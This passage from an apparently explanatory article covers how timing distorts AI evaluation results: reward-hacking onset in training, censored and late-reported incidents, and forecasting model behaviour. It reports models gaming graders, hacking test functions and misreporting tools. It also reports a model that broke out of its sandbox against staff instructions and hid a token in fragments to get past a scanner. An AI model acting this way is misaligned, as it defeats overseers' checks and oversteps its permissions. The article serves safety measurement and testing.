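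The agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions at step 500 but to 19.9% at step 1,000, when the training reward still looked healthy at 0.50. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting off long answers, but after Verma doubled the limit, the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

According to Verma, each part of the reward was scored separately, so the agent could earn points for behaving like a careful researcher without getting the answer right. The fix was to multiply the four behavioural parts by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and grows as the answer improves. After that, Verma reports, the agent no longer gained reward by getting worse.

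The timing and size of the fall are less certain than its direction. Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at around step 1,302, but the accompanying table already shows the lower accuracy at step 1,000. Two 500-question evaluations of the same checkpoint, from a later version of the agent, gave 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger gap than the fall.

### How far the score trails the model

Verma also reports that the training and held-out scores lagged behind the model's real capability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. If so, a team that stops a run after ten flat steps may be stopping while the model is still improving.

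The evidence for that number is thin. Verma's main example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on hard math problems. Its held-out accuracy rose from 1.2% at the start to 5.0% at step 10 and 29.7% at step 20. This is a good reason to be patient with a run that starts badly, but the whole rise took 20 steps. The training reward climbed over nearly the same period, from −0.96 to −0.25 in 23 steps. Neither curve visibly lagged the other by 50 steps.

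Nobody can observe "real capability" except through some test, so a team can only measure how far one score curve trails another. Verma suggests shifting the training curve against the held-out curve and finding the shift at which they correlate best. This takes little computation, but the published code tests only shifts in which the training score lags the held-out score, so it can't detect when the training score leads. Two curves that both rise steadily will also correlate well at almost any shift. A team should search in both directions and compare the changes in score from one test to the next rather than the raw scores.

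Smoothing alone can create a lag. A dashboard that plots the average of the last 100 steps shows a steady rise about 50 steps late. A team should therefore measure the lag on unsmoothed scores and test often enough to detect it. With a held-out test every 50 steps, as in one of Verma's runs, a lag of 50 to 100 steps spans only one or two measurements.

Verma worked alone on one or a few GPUs, mostly with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and tasks that a program can grade. These limits affect some findings more than others. The result about equal rewards follows from the formula, so it holds for any developer who uses GRPO, at any model size. Other teams have documented models that exploit their rewards, but when it happened to this search agent is weak evidence of when it would happen in another run. Verma measured the lag only in these runs and warns readers not to treat it as a constant.

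### Why an early safety test goes out of date

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. It can be very rare when training begins. If a model cheats on one attempt in 1,000, a safety test with 300 attempts has a 74% chance of finding no cheating.

Training then reinforces that rare attempt. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a hard problem fail and the other gets full marks by cheating. By the formula above, the cheating attempt's advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group. On a problem the model can't yet solve honestly, cheating may be the only behaviour that training rewards.

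Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, followed this process through 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They left one of two loopholes open. The first let the model write its own lenient version of run_tests(), the function it was told would check its code. The second let it pass by memorising the example answers printed in the problem. The software labelled every attempt at every step as correct, hacking or other, and the researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the attempts were hacks.

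A low initial cheating rate did not guarantee that cheating would take off late. Some models that rarely cheated before training picked up the exploit and quickly began using it more often, while one with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach the halfway mark. In the memorisation setting, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and blatant memorisation was much rarer, but memorisation eventually dominated.

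The onset also moved when the researchers changed the training settings. It came earlier with more attempts per problem, probably because a step with more attempts is more likely to include a cheat. If one attempt in 1,000 is a cheat, a step with 256 attempts has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a step with 1,024 attempts has a 64% chance. Giving the model easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems concentrated late in training, where few honest successes compete with the hacks.

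Even in runs with the same settings, hacking became dominant at different steps. The researchers trained the larger model ten times under each of eight recipes, then used five runs of each recipe to predict the median onset in the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the recipe that left the most easily hacked problems until last. For a recipe with a lower learning rate, the error was zero. This is probably because most of those runs ended before hacking became dominant, in which case the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. If so, those runs don't show whether hacking would have become dominant with more training.

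*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured each model at only three points, but it shows that the change can carry over to another task. The researchers used the programming benchmark HumanEval instead of the training environment, and tested the models once before any further training, once after supervised fine-tuning and once after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B had a hacking rate of 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate rose from 4% before any further training to 41% after reinforcement learning. A safety report on Qwen3-8B that stopped at fine-tuning would have been accurate at the time but would have greatly understated the final model's hacking rate.

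These experiments used small models, and *SimHack*'s loopholes were left open on purpose, so the rates don't apply to commercial systems. The order of events probably still applies, because any method that rewards successful attempts can strengthen an exploit once the model has found it.

### What Anthropic saw while training Claude Opus 4.8

Misbehaviour can also fade during training, so an early test can make the finished model look less safe than it is. According to the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic tested the model throughout post-training and worried most about the model's growing tendency to reason about how a grader would score its work.

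An automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training found that, in roughly 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

An early snapshot had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool, and it reasoned about what a grader would probably check even though the task never mentioned grading. Cases like this occurred relatively early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear instances of the final model reasoning openly in this way.

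It is harder to tell whether the habit disappeared or only stopped showing in the text. Anthropic also used an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In about 5% of sampled episodes, these descriptions suggested that the model was considering a grader that neither the task nor the model's visible output mentioned. A model can consider a grader without cheating it, and Anthropic classed 0.5% of episodes as exploitative, including some whose instructions referred to grading. Anthropic doesn't trust the tool to give precise rates. The 5% is also an average over post-training, so the released model's rate could be higher or lower.

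Anthropic concluded that the trend had not led to more unwanted behaviour. It then asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview noted that no test specifically targeted the gaming of training, and recommended confirming that a claim about late training was based on a check of the version Anthropic would release. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that better measurements would be desirable. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the visible behaviour faded, but only weak evidence about the underlying tendency. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties.

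### Tests at fixed steps

The basic correction is to test saved checkpoints at steps chosen in advance, starting with step 0, on problems that training never uses. Each test should use the same questions, answer-length limit and scoring program, so that a change in the score comes from the model. The test should also be large enough that it is unlikely to misrank checkpoints by chance.

Verma reads the held-out result together with the training reward and the share of groups whose attempts all score the same:

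| Training reward | Groups with equal rewards | Held-out accuracy | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Few or a moderate share | Not yet moving | The scores may be lagging | Continue |
| Flat | Most | Flat | Little or no training signal | Change the problems or the reward |
| Flat | Most | Rising | The model is learning from the few mixed groups | Continue and inspect those groups |
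| Rising | Any share | Falling | Reward hacking | Stop and examine the reward |

Tracking the model's behavior can give an earlier warning than tracking its reward. In a set of failed search-agent runs, Verma saw the number of searches per question jump about 15 training steps before the reward fell, and now treats a rise to 1.5 times the usual number as a warning. Those runs had several faults, so another team should set its own threshold.

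### Stopping rules that allow for the lag

A team should wait longer than the lag it has measured before ending a run whose scores are flat. If the lag is 80 steps and the team tests every 25, it should wait for four consecutive intervals without improvement, or 100 steps.

Waiting too long to stop a run can waste training steps. In Verma's run on school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B improved from 81.7% to 94.62% by step 100, but only to 94.85% by step 250. The last 150 steps gained about three questions out of 1,319, and Verma concluded that the run should have ended sooner. A rule with a 100-step wait would have stopped it at around step 200.

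Waiting 100 steps would be dangerous with a safety result. The 4-billion-parameter runs with the run_tests() loophole lasted about 190 steps on average, so the wait would have taken up about half of an average run. A team that sees its model exploiting the grader should pause immediately and examine the attempts. It should also act well before half of them are hacks. *SimHack* uses that threshold to mark when hacking has taken over, which is far too late for a safety limit.

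### Safety tests after every substantial stage

Developers should repeat safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, after each substantial block of reinforcement learning and on the release candidate. They should also retest after changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts, since each of these can change when hacking begins. If a test finds no hacking at step 100 but finds it at step 150, the behaviour became detectable between those steps. The team should keep the earlier checkpoint in case it needs to go back.

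A forecast can help a team decide when to check for hacking. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probability that an attempt at each training problem will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities according to patterns learned from real runs. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the median onset for the larger one with an average error of 11.3%, less than half the error of the prediction from five real runs. Fitting took about 133 GPU-hours of training, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model.

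The simulator also estimates the step by which a fifth of runs will have reached the onset, which is a more cautious guide than the median for scheduling a test. The researchers also used it to choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. The method works only for loopholes that the team already knows how to detect, so it can't predict the onset of an exploit that nobody has thought of.

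Repeating the same tests can't make up for a missing one either. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. Tests must also run long enough, because a model may find an exploit only after several rounds of the same task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found this with repeated word games.

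## What happens to a success or failure rate when some results are late?

An interim success or failure rate includes only the results that have arrived so far. If the late results resemble those, the rate is less precise but not biased. The rate is misleading when the time a result takes is related to its outcome, as when an agent stops once it succeeds but otherwise keeps trying.

### Unfinished tasks and unreported incidents

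If an agent is still working when the report goes out, its result is censored, but the developer knows that the task exists. An unreported incident is a harder problem because the developer doesn't know that it happened. The time between an incident and its appearance in the data is the reporting delay. Statisticians call incident data right-truncated when they include only incidents whose delay was short enough.

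A team can count the missing results in censored data and work out how much they could affect the rate, but it also has to estimate how many results are missing if the data is truncated.

The error from censoring follows a simple formula. Let p be the final success rate, a the share of eventual successes that have finished by the reporting date, and b the share of eventual failures that have finished. Among the finished tasks,

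successes / failures = [p / (1 − p)] × (a / b)

If successes and failures are equally likely to have finished, the success rate among finished tasks is right on average, however many tasks are missing. If successes finish sooner, that rate is too high, and if failures finish sooner, perhaps because the agent crashes early, it is too low.

### Two hundred tasks, 120 of them finished

In an invented example, a team gives an agent 100 short tasks and 100 long ones. By the reporting date, the agent has finished all the short tasks and succeeded at 80 of them. It has finished 20 of the long tasks and succeeded at 10. The agent will eventually succeed at 40 of the 100 long tasks, but the team can't know that yet.

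| Method | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks only | 90 of 120 | 75% |
| Unfinished tasks counted as failures | 90 of 200 | 45% |
| Short and long tasks weighted by their numbers | half of 80% plus half of 50% | 65% |
| Final result | 120 of 200 | 60% |

The 75% figure is too high mainly because short tasks make up five sixths of the finished tasks but only half of the full set. In the formula's terms, 90 of the 120 eventual successes have finished (75%), compared with 30 of the 80 eventual failures (37.5%). The first share is twice the second, so the odds of success are 3 among the finished tasks, double the 1.5 for the full set.

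Counting unfinished tasks as failures is correct once a deadline has passed. Here the agent is still working, so 45% is only the lowest possible final rate.

Weighting by length removes ten of the fifteen points of error. The other five remain because the long tasks that finished early succeeded 50% of the time, while long tasks as a whole will succeed 40% of the time. Long tasks are half of the set, so this ten-point difference raises the estimated overall rate by five points.

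The team cannot detect this error from the 120 finished results. The weighting assumes that the 80 remaining long tasks will go as well as the early ones, but the agent will succeed on only 30 of them. The 50% also has a standard error of about 11 points because it is based on just 20 tasks. An older, completed batch of tasks is more informative. If early finishers in that batch also did better than the rest, the team can adjust for that.

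Late results can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose the team started an identical agent on the same tasks a month earlier, and all of its results are in. If its success rate is 60% on the day the newer agent's is 75%, the team would see a 15-point improvement that doesn't exist. The team should compare the two agents at the same number of hours after each run started.

### Bounds on the final rate

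A team can calculate the lowest and highest possible final success rates without guessing. If all 80 unfinished tasks fail, the final rate is 90 of 200, or 45%. If they all succeed, it is 170 of 200, or 85%. The gap between the two rates always equals the share of tasks that are unfinished, which here is 40 percentage points.

Such a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once an agent succeeds at more than 30% of a set of hacking tasks. A lower bound of 45% already shows that the safeguards are required, and waiting for the other results would only delay them. If the threshold were 50%, the developer would need more results to decide.

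A team can narrow the range by assuming that the agent stops as soon as it succeeds. In that case, the unfinished long tasks will probably succeed no more often than the finished ones, so 65% becomes a reasonable upper limit. The assumption would be wrong for an agent that quickly gives up on tasks it can't do, which the team can check by reading some of the runs that finished early.

The bounds account only for the missing results. The final rate also has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, because these 200 tasks are a sample of the work the agent might do.

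### Tests too short for slow failures

A safety test can have every result in and still end too soon. Suppose an agent takes forbidden actions at a constant rate of 0.02 per hour. The chance that it has taken at least one by hour t is

1 − e^(−0.02t)

This gives a failure rate of about 2% for a one-hour run, 15% for eight hours and 62% for 48 hours. A one-hour test that finds a 2% failure rate is accurate for one-hour jobs, but applying that rate to a two-day job understates the chance of failure by a factor of about 30.

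If the rate is constant, the team can make the correction by dividing the number of failures by the total hours of running time and putting the result into the formula. Twenty failures in 1,000 hours give a rate of 0.02 per hour, whether the hours came from many short runs or a few long ones.

An agent may try forbidden routes only after it has used up the permitted ones. If that always takes more than an hour, even a thousand one-hour runs will include no attempts at a forbidden route.

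In July 2026, OpenAI described a failure of this kind in the long-running model whose problems its pre-release tests had missed. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those. Earlier models had given up on that step. This one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to block outside access, and then made its submission. A 30-minute test would therefore have recorded no escape.

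In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an authentication token, a credential that grants access to a system. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, which kept the whole token hidden from the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own. A monitor that checks one action at a time effectively has a very short observation window, so it can miss a failure that takes several actions.

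OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. This is a reason to expect the failure rate to rise as a run goes on. If it does, even a careful extrapolation from short runs would be too optimistic. It is unclear how much of the problem came from test length alone, because OpenAI did not publish the length of its earlier tests and the new model also differed from its predecessors, which tended to stop when they hit a restriction.

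OpenAI's main lesson for testing was that evaluations should match the length of real use. It trained the model to retain instructions over longer runs and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity.

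The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but this observation period is also short. If serious circumventions happened once every ten weeks on average, a four-week period would have none about 67% of the time.

### Estimating incidents that nobody has reported yet

Epidemiologists have long dealt with late reports. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021), which models deaths from COVID-19, found that 90% of deaths were in the data within ten weeks, so the count for the most recent weeks was always too low. Epidemiologists usually correct for this with a nowcast, which *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) defines as an estimate of how many events have happened on a given day but have not yet been reported.

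AI developers could use the same method for safety incidents. In the invented log below, staff report every incident within four weeks, and the log begins in week 1.

| Week of incident | Reports in first week | Second week | Third week | Fourth week | Total so far | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 8 | | 36 | 40 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | | | 21 | 30 |
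| 4 | 12 | | | | 12 | 30 |

The blank cells form what *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) calls the run-off triangle. One classical way to fill it is the chain ladder, which *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) reviews along with newer methods. It works from the growth of the running totals:

- For weeks 1 to 3, staff had filed 36 reports after one week and 63 after two, a factor of 1.75.
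- For weeks 1 and 2, the total grew from 42 after two weeks to 54 after three, a factor of about 1.29.
- For week 1, it grew from 18 after three weeks to 20 after four, a factor of about 1.11.

The product of the factors is 2.5, so staff report 1/2.5, or 40%, of incidents within a week. The 12 reports for week 4 therefore imply about 30 incidents.

In the totals so far, incidents appear to have fallen by two thirds since week 2. If the developer had added a safeguard at the start of week 4, it might conclude that the safeguard had nearly halved incidents, from 21 to 12. But according to the nowcast, there was no change between weeks 3 and 4.

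A dashboard that counts incidents by report date would show yet another pattern. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* (2020) explains that adding along a row gives the number of events that happened on a date, while adding along a diagonal gives the number reported on a date. The diagonals here add up to 8, 22, 28 and 31, so incidents seem to be rising. Most of that rise occurs because the log is new and its first weeks contain no reports of older incidents.

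A nowcast from so few reports is rough. Even if the 40% were exactly right, an estimate based on 12 reports would have a standard error of about 7 incidents. The 40% is also uncertain, and its last factor is estimated from only the 20 incidents of week 1.

This table also cannot recover incidents that nobody will ever report. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) treats this under-reporting separately from delay. If users never notice one in five of the files an agent deletes, 30 eventual reports correspond to about 37 or 38 incidents. To find the missing incidents, a developer has to review a random sample of sessions in full, including those that raised no alarm.

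### When the reporting delay changes

The factor of 2.5 is correct only while 40% of incidents are reported within a week. If a new automatic monitor raises that share to 60%, twelve reports imply 20 incidents, but the old factor still gives 30. If reviewers fall behind and the share drops to 20%, twelve reports imply 60 incidents, twice the nowcast of 30. Reviewers are most likely to fall behind when incidents surge, so the nowcast may be too low when the developer most needs an accurate one.

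If first-week reports rise from 12 to 18 in the newest row, there may be 50% more incidents, or staff may be reporting the same number of incidents faster. The newest row isn't enough to tell which happened. Later reports help, because fewer will follow if staff are reporting faster.

One approach in *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* holds the pattern of delays fixed over the whole period, which makes the estimate steadier but exposes it to this error. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* lets the pattern change over time and sets a maximum delay long enough to capture all the likely ones. An AI developer could do the equivalent by calculating the factors from recent weeks only, though they would then be based on fewer incidents.

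Changing delays are probably a bigger problem for AI developers than for health agencies, because developers replace their models and monitors so often. A developer should start a new table when it changes its monitor, and should keep automatic alarms separate from users' complaints. Alarms arrive sooner, so if they make up a growing share of reports, the average delay will fall even if neither source has become faster.

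### OpenAI's success rates on research tasks

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, gives the company's first set of monthly success rates for the agents that help its own researchers, covering January to July. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need to complete them and used an AI classifier to judge whether each had succeeded. Success rates generally rose across several of the groups. The graph left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

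A November update with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, reported a large rise between March and October:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The two series can't be joined because the November rates are for tasks that agents completed on their own, while September's successes included tasks where people had stepped in. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The commentator Naam also notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI updated its methodology between the reports.

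#### Uncertain outcomes

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could create a false rise in the success rate, hide a real one or make no difference. Suppose agents succeed at 40 of every 100 tasks in both January and July. In January, the classifier can identify 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures. That gives 32 known successes and 48 known failures, so the reported success rate is 32 out of 80, or 40%, which matches the true rate.

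By July, researchers are delegating longer tasks, and more of the failures end without a clear sign of failure. The classifier still settles 80% of the successes but only half of the failures. It now counts 32 successes and 30 failures, so the reported success rate is 52%, although the agents are no better. If successes had instead become harder to confirm, with only half of them settled, the counts would be 20 successes and 48 failures, and the rate would fall to 29%.

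Late results affect the newest months most, because their tasks have had the least time to show whether the work holds up. A developer could address this by publishing the number of uncertain outcomes for each month. In the July example, with 32 known successes, 30 known failures and 38 uncertain outcomes, readers could then calculate that the true success rate lay between 32% and 70%.

Even if the November estimates had the same exclusion, the agents probably did improve, though the size of the improvement is less certain. A rise from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds of success by 2.9, and a rise from 13% to 35% multiplies them by 3.6. By the formula for finished tasks, the exclusion could produce the whole increase only if the share of successes that the classifier could settle, relative to the share of failures, roughly tripled in seven months, which seems unlikely.

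#### Sparse points and a changing mix of tasks

OpenAI had a good reason to drop points based on few sessions. With 50 sessions and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, enough to make the monthly rate vary noticeably by chance. But the number of sessions depends on how much researchers trust the agents. If researchers started to delegate eight-hour tasks in large numbers only once agents could handle some of them, the graph would omit the months of early failures, so its line would start too high and understate the improvement.

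A shift towards easier work would have the opposite effect. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. OpenAI put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A team that delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task would have an overall success rate of 52%, which would rise to 68% if monitoring grew to four fifths of the total, even with no change in the agents.

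There is some sign of a shift in that direction. In January, most of the text OpenAI's agents produced for researchers was research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and run monitoring had grown notably. Those figures aren't split by task length, so they don't show what happened among the two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which would tend to lower success rates.

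OpenAI could separate the two effects by applying October's success rate for each kind of task to March's mix of tasks. The November report already has some of the data needed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

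Evaluators also have to decide which tasks to count. Naam adjusts OpenAI's results upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. This is reasonable for judging an agent's skill, but a manager who wants to know how often delegated work comes back finished should leave those tasks in.

### Forecasting questions that resolve early

Tests of how well a model predicts world events can take months or years to produce final results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the best procedure, which is to ask the model about events that haven't happened yet, wait until the questions resolve and then score the answers. Scoring before all the questions resolve favours some forecasters over others.

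In an invented set of 100 questions, each question asks whether some event will happen by the end of the year. Thirty of the events will happen. By June, 15 have happened, and the other 85 questions remain open because their events could still happen. Every resolved question therefore has the answer "yes".

A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Two crude forecasters, who give the same probability for every question, would score as follows:

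| Probability given to every event | Score in June, 15 questions | Final score, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The forecaster with the right average looks far worse in June but is far better by the end of the year. A team can avoid this error by waiting until each question's closing date to score it, even if the answer is known earlier.

Most researchers don't want to wait that long, so they test models on questions whose answers are already known and have the model forecast as if from an earlier date. But the fact that a question has already resolved can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" in 2025. A model that knows it is being scored in 2025 can work out that the answer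 is "no" without any skill at forecasting.

They looked for such questions in two published datasets. In the dataset by Halawi and colleagues, the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions could be inferred from the fact that they had resolved early. For example, one question asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The dataset included only questions that had resolved by January 2024, so the answer had to be yes. In the dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share of such questions was at least 10%.

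The effect on the overall score is probably modest. If a model would otherwise get 70% of those questions right, and the giveaway raises that to 100%, its accuracy on the whole test rises by about one point in the first dataset and three in the second. The true effect could be larger, since the percentages of affected questions are minimums. It could also be smaller, since the model has to notice the giveaway and use it. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated published results.

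They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the scoring date. This rule would exclude the question about the Queen in 2025 but allow it after April 2026. It leaves fewer questions, and these tend to concern the near future, so a good score is weaker evidence about forecasts that reach years ahead.

### Late human grading

Human graders can also change a result after a developer has announced it. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others that day and made further fixes later in the month. A count of successes at the time of release would have been too high.

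The same is likely for agents' research work in general. TechRadar reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. Here the first figure is too high even though every task has a result, because some results are provisional.

The order of grading can add to the error. Graders may start with the short answers, and an answer that two graders disagree on has to wait for a third. In both cases the hard answers are graded last, and a model is likely to do worse on them.

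A team can remove most of this bias by shuffling the answers before grading begins. If graders work through 200 answers in random order, the first 60 are a random sample of the whole set. If 60% of those are successes, the standard error is about 6 points. Without any assumption about the other 140 answers, the team could only place the success rate for the whole set within a 70-point range. The method works only if graders don't skip the difficult answers. If four of the 60 are still in dispute on the reporting date, the team can calculate the rate with all four as failures and again with all four as successes. The two rates will differ by less than seven points.

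## How well do a few weeks of use represent a whole release?

Even when every result is in, a failure rate describes only the weeks the data came from. Developers measure the rate over an observation window, the period from which they draw the data, and then apply it to months of later use. The window may be too short to contain rare failures. It may also differ from the rest of the release because people use the model differently at other times of year, or because the developer has since updated the system.

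### Part of a month against a whole month

In an invented log, staff record 90 incidents in September and 42 in the first 12 days of October.

| | September | October 1–12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 90 | 42 | −53% |
| Incidents per day | 3.0 | 3.5 | +17% |
| Sessions | 30,000 | 16,000 | |
| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | 3.0 | 2.6 | −13% |

The second incident count is half the first, but it covers 12 days instead of 30, so incidents per day rose. Use of the agent grew faster, from 1,000 sessions a day to about 1,333, so incidents per session fell. A manager staffing the review team needs the daily rate, while someone who wants to know whether the agent has become safer needs the rate per session.

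If people mostly use the agent at work, weekends distort the daily rate too. September 2026 had 22 weekdays in 30 days, and the first 12 days of October had only eight. If every incident happened on a weekday, the rate rose from 4.1 to 5.3 per weekday, or 28%. Comparing only whole weeks avoids this problem.

The rise may also be due to chance. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so October's daily rate is 3.5 give or take 0.5, and September's is 3.0 give or take 0.3. The gap between them is smaller than its standard error of about 0.6.

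### How rare failures escape a short window

If a behaviour occurs at rate r, the chance that a sample of n replies contains no example of it is about e^(−nr). Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behaviour needs a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. A sample of that size could therefore contain no failures even if a product that sends 10 million replies a day produces about 300 failures a day.

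A longer window captures more events, but conditions are also more likely to change during it. The mix of students and office workers can shift with their calendars, a news event can prompt a wave of new questions, and a developer may add a tool or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A three-month average may then describe a mix of conditions that no longer exists.

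### When the users and tasks change

The users of AI agents have been changing quickly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who sent it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

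Growth like this can make an improving agent look worse. Suppose that in January an agent takes an unwanted action in 1% of developers' sessions and 4% of everyone else's, and that developers account for 80% of sessions. The overall rate is 1.6%. By June the two rates have fallen to 0.8% and 3.5%, but developers account for only half of sessions, so the overall rate has risen to about 2.2%.

Holding the mix fixed corrects the comparison. If r(k) is the rate for group k and w(k) is that group's share of sessions in a chosen reference period, the adjusted rate is

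w(1) × r(1) + w(2) × r(2) + …

With January's shares, June's rate is 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 3.5%, or about 1.3%, which shows the improvement. The unadjusted 2.2% is still the right figure for how often June's users met a failure. The adjustment needs results for every group in both periods, so if hardly anyone sent eight-hour tasks in January, there is no reliable earlier rate to compare with June's.

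### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before a release, a developer has no weeks of use at all for the new model. It does have conversations with the old one, and it can check how the new model would have continued them. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series of models. It has four steps:

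1. The team draws random user messages from recent conversations with the current model and deletes everything that came after each message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. A grader, here another AI model, checks each reply for a fixed list of unwanted behaviours. The share of replies with a given behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
4. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

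The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine were kinds of misconduct, such as the model falsely claiming to have finished work. The team left out business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

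Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise than invented ones, so the model is less likely to behave well merely because it is being tested. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from a test, it labelled nearly all of the standard tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

For GPT-5.4, the team froze its forecasts before anyone looked at the real conversations set aside to check them. It filed a first set before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and filed a revised set on April 20, 2026, after the release but a day before it looked at the outcomes. For the earlier models, the team worked retrospectively, using releases whose results already existed.

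#### Forecasting the direction of change

The replay usually predicted correctly whether a behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of conversations in which earlier models misbehaved and covers nine of the harmful-content categories. Over three releases, 13 rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

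This gap overstates the difference a little. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the test's prompts, so the test predicted no change. On the other ten comparisons, the replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16.

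#### Forecasting the rate itself

Predicting how often a behaviour would occur was harder. The table gives six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
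| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a true rate of 10 would typically be estimated as about 15 or 7. Errors of that size would be acceptable for many decisions, but the largest errors are much worse.

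The obvious rival forecast is that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues compared the two with a score that measures how surprising the real counts were under each forecast. If K of N replies show the behaviour and the forecast rate is p, the score is

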